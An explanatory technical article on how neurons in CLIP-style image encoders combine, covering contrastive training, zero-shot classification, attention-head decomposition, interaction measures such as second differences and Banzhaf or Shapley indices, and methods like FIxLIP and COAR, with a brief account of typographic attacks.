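# Neuron interactions in vision-language encoders and their role in zero-shot classification

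## CLIP, zero-shot classification and the parts of the image encoder

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in the same space. A picture of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" should have vectors that are close together. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Because CLIP can turn any class name into a vector, it can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of those classes.

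The prediction depends on one vector per image, which tens of thousands of neurons in the image encoder help to build. Explaining a prediction requires knowing how these neurons combine. Often their joint effect is just the sum of their separate contributions, and this can be true even when a contribution passes through several later parts of the network. In other cases, one neuron's effect depends on whether another neuron is active, and only this dependence is strictly an interaction.

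### Contrastive training and the zero-shot rule

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images, each with a text that accompanied it on the internet. At each training step the two encoders process a batch of 32,768 such pairs. The measure of fit between an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine similarity of the image's vector, $x=M_{\text{image}}(I)$, and the text's vector, $y=M_{\text{text}}(t)$:

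$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{x^\top y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training raises the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowers that of the billion or so false pairings in the same batch. For each image, the procedure multiplies the similarities to all the texts by a learned scale $s$, turns them into probabilities, and penalises a low probability for the true text:

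$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s\,\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s\,\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j))}$$

The same calculation then runs from each text to all the images, and the loss averages the two directions. The loss depends only on how much closer an image vector lies to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the words of the caption. A model that predicted a bag of words learned ImageNet classes three times as fast as one that predicted the exact text, and the matching task was four times as efficient as predicting a bag of words.

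Zero-shot classification reuses the comparison between image and text vectors. Each class name is put into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the image vector. The template helps because captions on the internet are rarely one word long and because a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes. On ImageNet, this single template raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5. The best model reached 76.2 percent, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

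Once the text vectors exist they stay fixed, so they act as the weights of a linear classifier. This makes it easy to compare two classes. The margin between classes $a$ and $b$ is the difference between the image's two scores. With $v$ for the image vector and $u_a$, $u_b$ for the text vectors scaled to length 1,

$$m(I)=\mathrm{sim}(I,a)-\mathrm{sim}(I,b)=\frac{\langle v,\;u_a-u_b\rangle}{\|v\|}$$

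In a toy space with two dimensions instead of several hundred, a photograph of a dog has the vector $v=(3,4)$, of length 5. The text vector for "dog" is $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and the one for "piggy bank" is $(1,\,0)$. The similarities are 0.96 and 0.60, so the margin is 0.36 in favour of "dog". If $v$ is the sum of two components' contributions, $(1,3)$ and $(2,1)$, the margin splits exactly into 0.32 from the first component and 0.04 from the second.

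Deleting the contribution $(1,3)$ leaves the shorter vector $(2,1)$, whose margin is about 0.09 instead of 0.04. Dividing by the length never changes which class wins, but it does change the size of the margin, so even this simple model is not quite additive when parts are removed.

Radford and colleagues capped the scale $s$ at 100. At that value, even a margin of 0.02 gives odds of about seven to one.

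### Two kinds of image encoder

OpenAI's original series has eight image encoders: three vision transformers (ViTs) and five ResNets, which are convolutional networks.

A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final value becomes the image vector. All of these pass through a stack of layers (12 in ViT-B/32, the "base" model with patches 32 pixels wide). Each layer has an attention block and then an MLP block (multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vectors that it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result, so every position carries a running sum, the residual stream:

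$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}$$

$Z^l$ holds the vectors of all positions after layer $l$, and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ projects the class token's vector into the image-text space. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each block and before the projection.

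Attention is the only step in a ViT that moves information between positions. Each attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every position's vector. The match between the class token's query and a patch's key sets the weight $a_i$ of that patch, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i a_i W_{VO}\,z_i$, to the class token. Here $z_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $W_{VO}$ is a fixed matrix.

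An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, the output matrix. Each entry after the nonlinearity is a neuron, and its value at position $i$ is its activation, $p_i$. The neuron adds, or "writes", $p_i w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its column of the output matrix. It writes along the same line for every image, and only the amount varies.

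In the ResNets, small filters slide across the image, and a neuron is one channel, the whole map of activations that one filter produces. Some researchers instead use "neuron" for a single position in that map (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). ResNet blocks also add their output to their input, but a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, follows each addition. How much of a contribution remains therefore depends on the other contributions at the same channel and position, so the image vector is not a plain sum of the layers' outputs.

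The encoder ends with attention pooling, a single attention layer that reduces the feature map to one vector, using a query computed from the average over all positions. This is the only step between the neurons in the last convolutional layer and the output.

The ViT has since become the standard image encoder. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes contrastive dual encoders, nearly all of which use a ViT, as the dominant approach to transferable visual representations. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (May 2026) ran its experiments on CLIP and two current successors, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2. Many multimodal language models also use encoders from this family to process images; *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) names Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as examples.

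CLIP's successors differ from it. For example, the original SigLIP uses a sigmoid loss that scores each image-text pair separately. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains that SigLIP also pools the patch vectors with an extra attention layer after the last transformer layer, which CLIP's ViT does not have. Most studies of individual neurons have used OpenAI's models from 2021, so their numbers may not apply to the encoders that people now deploy.

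### Single neurons as concept detectors

Researchers had good reason to study activations first, because they are easy to record and can show which inputs make a neuron fire most strongly. Feucht and Bau describe how Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009 to search for such an input by optimisation, and how later researchers took the regions of real images that activated a neuron most strongly and compared them with known objects. In one scene classifier, removing a single "snow" neuron lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. Such results can make it seem that a network can be understood one neuron at a time.

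Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this approach to CLIP, mainly to the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet. They found neurons that respond to one subject across different kinds of picture. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, fires for photographs of the costumed hero, comic drawings and an image of the word "spider". They sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things). They could not interpret the remaining 6 percent.

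To study how such neurons combine into classes, they then fitted a sparse linear classifier to the neurons' activations, so that each ImageNet class used only about three neurons. The right class was among its top five predictions 56.4 percent of the time. This is well below the 95 percent that Radford and colleagues' best zero-shot model reached, but remarkable given how few neurons each class used.

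This classifier had learned from labels, so it was not zero-shot. To interpret zero-shot classes in a similar way, Goh and colleagues ignored the spatial layout in the pooling step. Each class score then becomes a weighted sum of neuron activations, with weights that come from the text. In these sums, "jealous" was a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and "surprised" was celebration plus shock. They checked these interpretations by raising the top neuron's activation on a blank image, which raised the score for the emotion word.

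The check supports the claim that the neuron pushes towards the word. It doesn't show whether the formula exactly predicts the combined effect of two neurons, because only one neuron was raised at a time. A linear formula couldn't reveal an interaction anyway, because it has no interaction term.

In the best-known example from this work, OpenAI reports that a finance neuron, number 1330, responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that forcing it to fire can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. Adding dollar signs to the picture can force the neuron to fire. Placing a written word, or here a string of symbols, in an image to make CLIP misclassify it is called a typographic attack, and it can be done with pen and paper.

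Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed by overlaying text on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and classifying the results with a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The text changed only 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. With "trash" added, the classifier labeled 95.4 percent of the pictures as waste containers. "Shark" led it to label 62.2 percent as great white sharks, and "meow" led it to label 46.5 percent as Siamese cats. The dollar signs succeeded on only 36.4 percent, so in most pictures the rest of the image outweighed any effect they had on the finance neuron.

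Individual neurons' activations often don't show which concept CLIP has recognised, partly because many concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple combination of "California" and "city". Most of the people CLIP recognises have no dedicated neuron either. Other neurons are polysemantic. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, so its activation alone is not enough to identify which of the three is in the picture.

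Activations show what drives a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the image vector. This matters less in the last layer of a ResNet, where only the pooling step separates the neurons from the image vector. Most neurons in a ViT are followed by several more layers of attention and MLPs, so a strongly active neuron may barely change the image vector.

### Measuring effects on the output

The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the output through the residual stream alone. For a ViT neuron, this is $p_0\,Pw$, the vector it writes at the class token (position 0), projected into the image-text space. What the neuron writes at the patches has no direct effect, because the output is read from the class token and only attention can carry information from the patches to it.

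The indirect effect is the total change in the output when someone alters the component and recomputes everything after it. It includes changes through every route, including the direct one. Later components may partly compensate for the alteration, so the indirect effect can understate the component's contribution.

To measure a component's direct or indirect effect, researchers can use mean-ablation, which replaces the component's contribution with its average over a set of images. This removes only the part that varies between images. Zero is a poor replacement because it also removes the constant part. If a neuron adds the same vector for every image, setting it to zero shifts every image vector, even though the neuron carries no information about which image is present. For a direct effect, researchers replace the contribution in the final sum and leave the later layers' outputs unchanged.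 For an indirect effect, they replace the activation itself and rerun the later layers.

### Late attention heads and TextSpan

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used direct effects to find out which layers of a ViT build the image vector. Because each block only adds to the residual stream, the image vector is exactly a sum:

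$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}$$

The subscript "cls" denotes the class token. For layer normalisation, they measured the scale factor on each image and folded it into $P$. They mean-ablated the direct effects of all the MLP blocks at once in three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 70.22 to 67.04 percent in ViT-B-16, the smallest model, from 75.25 to 74.12 percent in ViT-L-14, and from 77.95 to 76.30 percent in ViT-H-14, the largest.

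These losses are small, so the MLPs' direct contribution to the output is nearly constant across images. Ablating the direct effects of all but the last four attention blocks also made little difference, but ablating those four as well reduced accuracy drastically. Most of the direct contribution that distinguishes one image from another therefore comes from the late attention layers.

An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, and each contribution is a vector in the image-text space, which also contains vectors for sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to label the heads with a method called TextSpan, which takes one head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 candidate descriptions. It picks the description whose direction captures the most variance in the head's contributions, removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining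 descriptions, and repeats.

In ViT-L-14, the descriptions chosen for one head were of shapes ("A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle"), and those for other heads were of colours, numbers of objects or places. Gandelsman and colleagues then kept only the part of each late head's contribution that lay along its 60 chosen descriptions and replaced everything else in the sum with averages. Accuracy fell only from 75.25 percent for the full model to 72.77 percent.

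The labels also helped reduce errors caused by misleading backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to classify the birds by background. Mean-ablating the heads with location labels raised ViT-L-14's accuracy on its worst group from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Ablating ten randomly chosen heads reached 57.7 percent in the best of five trials, so some of the gain does not depend on the labels. The improvement in ViT-H-14 was much smaller, from 37.2 to 43.3 percent.

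Not every head has a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may make sense only in combination with others. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TextSpan to six models and concluded that heads in larger models specialise more. In OpenCLIP models trained on the LAION-2B dataset, the share of heads with at least three descriptions that fit their label was 0.166 for ViT-B-16 and 0.562 for ViT-L-14. The difference was slight in OpenAI's models, with 0.437 for ViT-B-32 and 0.453 for ViT-L-14.

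Neurons make up the MLP blocks, whose direct contribution to the output barely varies with the image. But the ablation behind that finding changed only the final sum. The late attention heads still received everything that earlier MLPs had written to the residual stream, including anything neurons had written on the patches. If neurons matter to the prediction, they must therefore act mostly through later layers.

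Ablating neurons one at a time and recomputing the network does not show what each neuron contributes to the output, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others compensate for the missing one. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) instead studied second-order effects, which are a neuron's effects on the output through the values of later attention heads.

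## What an interaction between neurons is and how it is measured

If the attention weights stay fixed, the second-order effects of different neurons are additive. In the full network, however, one neuron's effect can depend on another's activity. To detect this, researchers compare an image's score in four conditions: with both neurons, with only neuron A, with only neuron B, and with neither. They remove a neuron by replacing its activation with a baseline value, such as its mean.

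### The second difference

The pairwise interaction is the second difference of the four scores:

$$\Delta_{AB}=m(AB)-m(A)-m(B)+m(\varnothing)$$

Here $m(AB)$ is the score (or the margin between two classes) with both neurons present, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with neither. All other neurons stay in place. The terms can also be grouped in pairs:

$$\Delta_{AB}=[m(AB)-m(B)]-[m(A)-m(\varnothing)]$$

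The left bracket is A's effect when B is present, and the right bracket is its effect when B is absent. If the two effects are equal, the neurons do not interact. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the same interpretation and notes that A and B can swap roles.

Suppose the score is 2.0 with both neurons, 1.9 with only A, 1.8 with only B and 0.6 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 − 1.9 − 1.8 + 0.6 = −1.1. Alone, A adds 1.3 and B adds 1.2, but together they add only 1.4. This is called redundancy, because either neuron alone produces most of the increase. Now suppose the score is 2.0 with both neurons and 0.6 in the other three conditions. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = +1.4. Neither neuron raises the score without the other, which is called synergy.

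Removing neurons one at a time and adding up the effects gives the wrong total in both cases. For the redundant pair, removing A causes a drop of 0.2 and removing B a drop of 0.1, so both look unimportant, yet removing both causes a drop of 1.4. For the synergistic pair, removing either neuron alone causes the same drop as removing both, 1.4, so adding up the single removals gives 2.8, twice what the pair contributes.

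The sign of an interaction depends on whether a study records the score or the drop in the score, and many record the drop. For the redundant pair, the joint drop of 1.4 exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 1.1, so the same interaction now has a plus sign. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines interactions between neurons in language models this way. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) also puts a minus sign in front of the second difference but describes positive values as synergy, even though the redundant pair above would score +1.1 by its formula.

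### Three meanings of the word

Researchers use "interaction" for three different things, which need different measurements.

Some researchers use "interaction" to mean that two neurons fire together. They can measure this from recorded activations, without altering the network. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' scores multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by a factor that grows as their output vectors become less parallel. Such a score cannot show whether the neurons' effects add. For example, two neurons in the last MLP layer of a ViT may fire for exactly the same images of dogs, but their contributions to the image vector add up, apart from normalisation, because no attention or MLP layer follows.

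"Synergy" and "redundancy" also have a statistical sense. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each attention head's output while language models generated 100-token answers. They then estimated how much information each pair of heads carried only jointly (synergy) and how much of the same information each head carried on its own (redundancy). Synergy dominated in the middle layers. Disabling the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than disabling heads in random order. This is evidence that those heads matter, but not that their effects on the output are non-additive.

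Others use "interaction" to mean that two components lie on the same path, so that one passes on what the other wrote. For example, a neuron in layer 5 may write to a patch, and a head in layer 10 may carry the result to the class token. Researchers find such links, a form of composition, by splitting the output into contributions from individual paths. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) does this for paths through one neuron and one attention head. Even a long path can make an additive contribution to the output.

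The second difference measures the remaining meaning, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose that B is active only because an earlier neuron, A, excites it. Removing A deactivates B, so the score falls to 0.6 whether A, B or both are missing, and the interaction is +1.4. Two neurons in the same layer would produce the same four scores if a later neuron responded only when both were active. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check whether removing A changes B's activation.

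### Joint ablation and the rest of the network

The most direct measurement is joint ablation, which removes both neurons at once and compares the result with removing each one alone. For a small group, researchers can test every combination. Yavuz, for example, measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 MLP neurons in small language models. Results differ between components. In Yavuz's second experiment, at most 11 of 660 pairs in any model departed clearly from additivity, whereas *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a group of attention heads whose joint removal had almost twice the sum of their individual effects.

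A single second difference also depends on which other neurons are present. Suppose the score is 2.0 if at least one of A, B and a third neuron, C, is present, and 0.6 otherwise. With C present, the interaction between A and B is 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 2.0 = 0. With C removed, it is 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4. An experimenter who leaves the rest of the network intact would conclude that A and B do not interact, although they are perfect substitutes.

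Interaction indices from game theory deal with this by averaging. They treat the components as players and the score as what a group of players achieves together. The Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average of the second difference over all subsets $S$ of the other components:

$$I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{A,B\}}\Delta_{AB}(S)$$

$$\Delta_{AB}(S)=m(S\cup\{A,B\})-m(S\cup\{A\})-m(S\cup\{B\})+m(S)$$

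$N$ is the set of all $n$ components. In the three-neuron example the average of 0 and −1.4 is −0.7.

The Shapley interaction index averages the same differences with other weights, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) writes as

$$\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}$$

These weights give every subset size the same total weight, from the empty set to all $n-2$ other components. The plain Banzhaf index weights every subset equally, so its average depends mostly on subsets with about half of the components, because most subsets are about that size.

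If an experimenter keeps each of 36,864 neurons with probability one half, nearly every sample lacks between 49 and 51 percent of them. An encoder in that state may no longer recognise anything, and the Banzhaf index would then describe a broken network. The weighted Banzhaf index can avoid this by letting the researcher choose the probability $p$ that each other component is present. In the example, the weighted index equals −1.4 × (1 − p), which is −0.14 at $p=0.9$. A high $p$ keeps the network close to its normal state but hides the redundancy between two components when further backups are present. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that averaging the weighted index over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley index.

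### Second derivatives

Researchers can also estimate an interaction without removing anything. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two activations and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are their baseline values, then for small changes

$$\Delta_{AB}\approx\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a_A\,\partial a_B}\,(a_A-b_A)(a_B-b_B)$$

The mixed second derivative measures how quickly A's influence on the score changes as B's activation changes. Computing it takes little compute because, for a given image, one additional pass through the network's gradient computation gives the derivatives for A paired with every other neuron.

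The approximation is poor when the score changes abruptly or levels off between the baseline and the actual activation. For example, if two activations each range from 0 to 1 and the score is 0.6 plus 1.4 times the larger one, the interaction over the full range is −1.4. But the mixed derivative is zero wherever the activations differ, because only the larger one affects the score locally. ReLU layers, like those in CLIP's ResNets, cause the same problem. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so it adds nothing to the second derivative even when removing two neurons together would push its input across zero.

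Chowdhury and colleagues use both joint ablation and this approximation to group MLP neurons in language models that they had fine-tuned to rank search results. They measure the score immediately after the neurons' own layer, with a readout that they write as a linear function of the residual stream. Two neurons in the same layer can interact only if something non-linear follows them. With a linear readout their contributions simply add up, so the second difference should be zero. A nonzero value would have to come from something outside the formula, such as a normalisation step.

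The score itself is also slightly non-additive, because removing a neuron changes the length of the image vector. Keeping the length at its original value in all four conditions avoids counting this effect as an interaction between neurons.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Every one of these measures depends on what replaces a missing activation. Suppose that part of the score is the product of two activations, $a_A a_B$. The second difference is then exactly $(a_A-b_A)(a_B-b_B)$. On an image where A's activation is 3 and B's is 2, the results are:

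| Baseline | A's baseline | B's baseline | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Mean over one set of images | 2.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Mean over a set where B is usually more active | 2.5 | 4 | −1 |
| A corrupted image that leaves A unchanged | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The network and the image are the same in every row, yet even the sign changes.

Zero is a common choice, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. For example, Yavuz studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right and the wrong answer by 27 percent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level for every question, so the model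 depended on a constant signal rather than on information about a particular city.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2-small, using a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the mean. These results are for single components. Spoofing could be worse for pairs, since two false signals may contradict or reinforce each other in ways that never occur in the intact network.

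A corrupted image is the best baseline for a narrow question. To study the finance neuron's part in a typographic attack on the photograph of the dog, a researcher could use activations from the photograph without dollar signs as the baseline for the version with them. Neurons that respond only to the dog would then keep their values, and the interactions would concern what the dollar signs changed. The mean suits the broader question of how this image differs from an average one.

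### The number of pairs

A ViT-B has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{36{,}864\times 36{,}863}{2}\approx 679\text{ million}$$

The intact run and the runs with one neuron removed can be reused for every pair, so each pair needs only one more forward pass. At 1,000 passes per second, measuring all pairs for a single image takes almost eight days. This tests each pair in only one context, with all other neurons in place. There are also more than 8 trillion groups of three neurons.

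*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every pair of components. The method switches random subsets of components off, records the output each time, fits an ensemble of small decision trees to the results and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It works best when strong interactions are few and the members of a strongly interacting group also interact in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues found both properties when the components were words in a film review, or the patches and words of an image-caption pair given to CLIP ViT-B/32.

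They also applied the method to attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up a larger share of the effects in deeper layers. They used at most $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ components. For all the neurons of a ViT-B, this would be about 4.5 million runs per image, far fewer than 679 million. But their inputs had at most 512 components, and nobody knows whether neurons in CLIP meet the method's assumptions.

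### Interactions between image regions and words in CLIP

The most developed interaction methods for CLIP work on its inputs. Their components are image patches and words, not neurons.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from a second difference between a whole image $I$ and a whole caption $t$. The baselines are a black image $I_0$ and a text $t_0$ made of padding tokens:

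$$f(I,t)-f(I_0,t)-f(I,t_0)+f(I_0,t_0)$$

They rewrite this as an integral of mixed second derivatives along the way from the baselines to the actual inputs. The image encoder never receives the text and the text encoder never receives the image, so each mixed derivative splits into a product of first derivatives, one from each encoder. Moeller and colleagues average each encoder's first derivatives over 50 steps and multiply the results:

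$$A_{ij}=(x-x_0)_i\Big(\sum_k J^{\text{image}}_{ki}\,J^{\text{text}}_{kj}\Big)(y-y_0)_j$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the features of the image and the text, $x_0$ and $y_0$ are those of the baselines, and $J_{ki}$ is the average influence of feature $i$ on coordinate $k$ of the encoder's output. Summing over the features of each patch and each word gives one number per patch-word pair. These numbers sum to the second difference, apart from numerical error.

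To test the method, Moeller and colleagues checked whether the patch with the highest value for an object's name lay inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. On about 3,500 image-caption pairs from the COCO dataset, the patch was inside the box 79.0 percent of the time for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The best competing method reached 54.6 percent. For a model trained on the LAION dataset, the figure was 63.3 percent, and it rose to 83.2 percent after further training on COCO.

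They also studied images with two different objects. The values between an object's name and its own region were positive in 97.1 percent of cases, and the values between its name and the other object's region were negative in 65.6 percent, so a mismatch often lowers the score. One limitation is that they usually applied the method to features from the second-to-last layer. By then, attention has mixed information from many patches, so a feature at one position doesn't belong strictly to that part of the image.

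Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP, which masks patches and words instead of taking derivatives. Each patch or word stays in place with probability $p$. FIxLIP then fits a simple formula to the similarities of the masked inputs:

$$\hat m(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

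$M$ is the set of patches and words left in place, and the fitted pair terms $e_{ij}$ are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. Unlike Moeller and colleagues' method, FIxLIP also gives individual effects and interactions between two patches or between two words.

The independence of the two encoders also reduces computation here, because FIxLIP can encode $m$ masked images and $m$ masked texts, then compare every image with every text to get $m^2$ similarities. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million similarities per explanation, which can come from about 1,450 masked images and as many masked texts. This made running the model over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. Even so, a ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens gives 25,425 pairs. For large inputs, Baniecki and colleagues keep only the 72 patches and words with the strongest individual effects,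 which leaves 2,556 pairs.

As a sanity check, they joined four ImageNet pictures into one image and paired it with a text that named between one and four of the objects. The test measures how much of the total interaction strength has the right sign: positive between a word and its own object, negative between a word and the other pictures. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over 500 inputs, were:

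| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (individual effects only) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (individual effects only) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Random values would score 0.25. Methods that don't measure interactions do badly when the text names several objects, because they give a patch the same value for every word. Moeller and colleagues' method does best on these texts. FIxLIP was better at finding the groups of patches and words whose removal lowers the similarity most. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to its inclusion of the effects of individual patches and words, and of interactions within the image and within the text. In one of their examples, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch with the printed word "dollar".

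Patch-word interactions are not evidence that the image encoder is non-additive, because CLIP's score multiplies an image vector by a text vector. Patches and words would therefore interact even if the image vector were a sum of one contribution per patch. In zero-shot classification the class vectors are fixed, so a patch-word interaction becomes an individual effect of the patch on a class score. FIxLIP's terms for pairs of patches are more relevant to interactions between neurons, since they can reflect non-additive steps inside the image encoder.

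### From patches to neurons

Moeller and colleagues' shortcut does not work for pairs of neurons. It requires the two inputs to pass through separate encoders, but two neurons in the image encoder share all the layers that follow them. Their mixed derivative therefore does not split into two first derivatives, so researchers would have to compute second derivatives through those layers and average them between the baseline and the actual activations.

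FIxLIP could in principle treat neurons as its components. It would replace activations with a baseline instead of masking patches, and the score would be the margin between two fixed classes. Researchers would have to decide whether to replace a neuron's activations at all positions together or at each position separately. In a ViT-B/32, which has 49 patches and a class token, treating positions separately would multiply the number of components by 50. Combining masked images with masked texts would no longer reduce computation, because each new set of replaced neurons would need its own run of the image encoder.

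In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted such a formula to internal components, but without pair terms. Their method, COAR, removes random subsets of components and fits one weight per component to predict the margin on a given image. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, they used 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix, and ran 200,000 random removals, each taking out 5 percent of the components.

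In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, COAR's predictions for new removals had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single removals. An additive formula can therefore predict joint removals fairly well if its weights are estimated from joint removals. The remaining error includes the error from estimating so many weights with a limited number of runs, so it is not a measure of interaction. Shah and colleagues also used COAR to identify components to remove from a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, which raised its accuracy under synthetic typographic attacks from 51 to 89 percent.

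Adding a term for every pair of neurons in a ViT-B would require estimating 679 million numbers. If 5 percent of the neurons are missing in each run, both neurons in a given pair are missing in only one run in 400, or about 500 times in 200,000 runs. In each of those runs, about 1,840 other neurons are missing as well.

Studying only the components with the strongest individual effects, as FIxLIP does, would discard redundant pairs if those effects were measured by single removals. In the first example, removing A lowered the score by 0.2 and removing B lowered it by 0.1, so neither neuron would be selected, although removing both lowers it by 1.4. Yavuz warns that his selection may miss "purely synergistic" neurons. He defines interactions on drops in the score, so he calls a pair synergistic if its effect appears only when both neurons are removed, even though its second difference is negative.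 A selection based on joint removals, like COAR's, is less likely to overlook such a pair, because some of the runs remove one neuron while the other is already missing.

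## How neurons reach the output through later attention heads

Ablation measures how much a neuron matters, but not how it changes the image vector. Most neurons in a ViT can change it only through later layers, and the shortest route has two steps. The neuron writes to a patch or to the class token, then a later attention head carries part of what it wrote to the class token, where it contributes directly to the output. The second-order effect, which Gandelsman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, is the total over all these two-step routes.

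### The formula

A neuron in layer $l$ has activation $p_i(I)$ at position $i$ of image $I$ and adds $p_i(I)\,w$ to the residual stream. This term is still part of the vector $z_i$ that each later layer receives.

A later head adds $\sum_i a_i W_{VO}\,z_i$ to the class token. Once the attention weights $a_i$ are known, this expression is linear in $z_i$. The head's output therefore splits into one term for everything that earlier blocks wrote, and this neuron's term is $\sum_i a_i\,p_i\,W_{VO}\,w$. Projecting it with $P$ and adding up all heads $h$ in all later layers $l'$ gives the second-order effect:

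$$\phi(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i(I)\Big)\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w$$

For each head, the bracket is a single number, the average of the neuron's activations over all positions, weighted by that head's attention. The rest, $P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w$, is a vector that depends only on the model's weights. Each later head can therefore carry the neuron's contribution in only one direction, and the image determines how much goes in that direction. The formula can be computed from one ordinary run of the encoder, without ablation.

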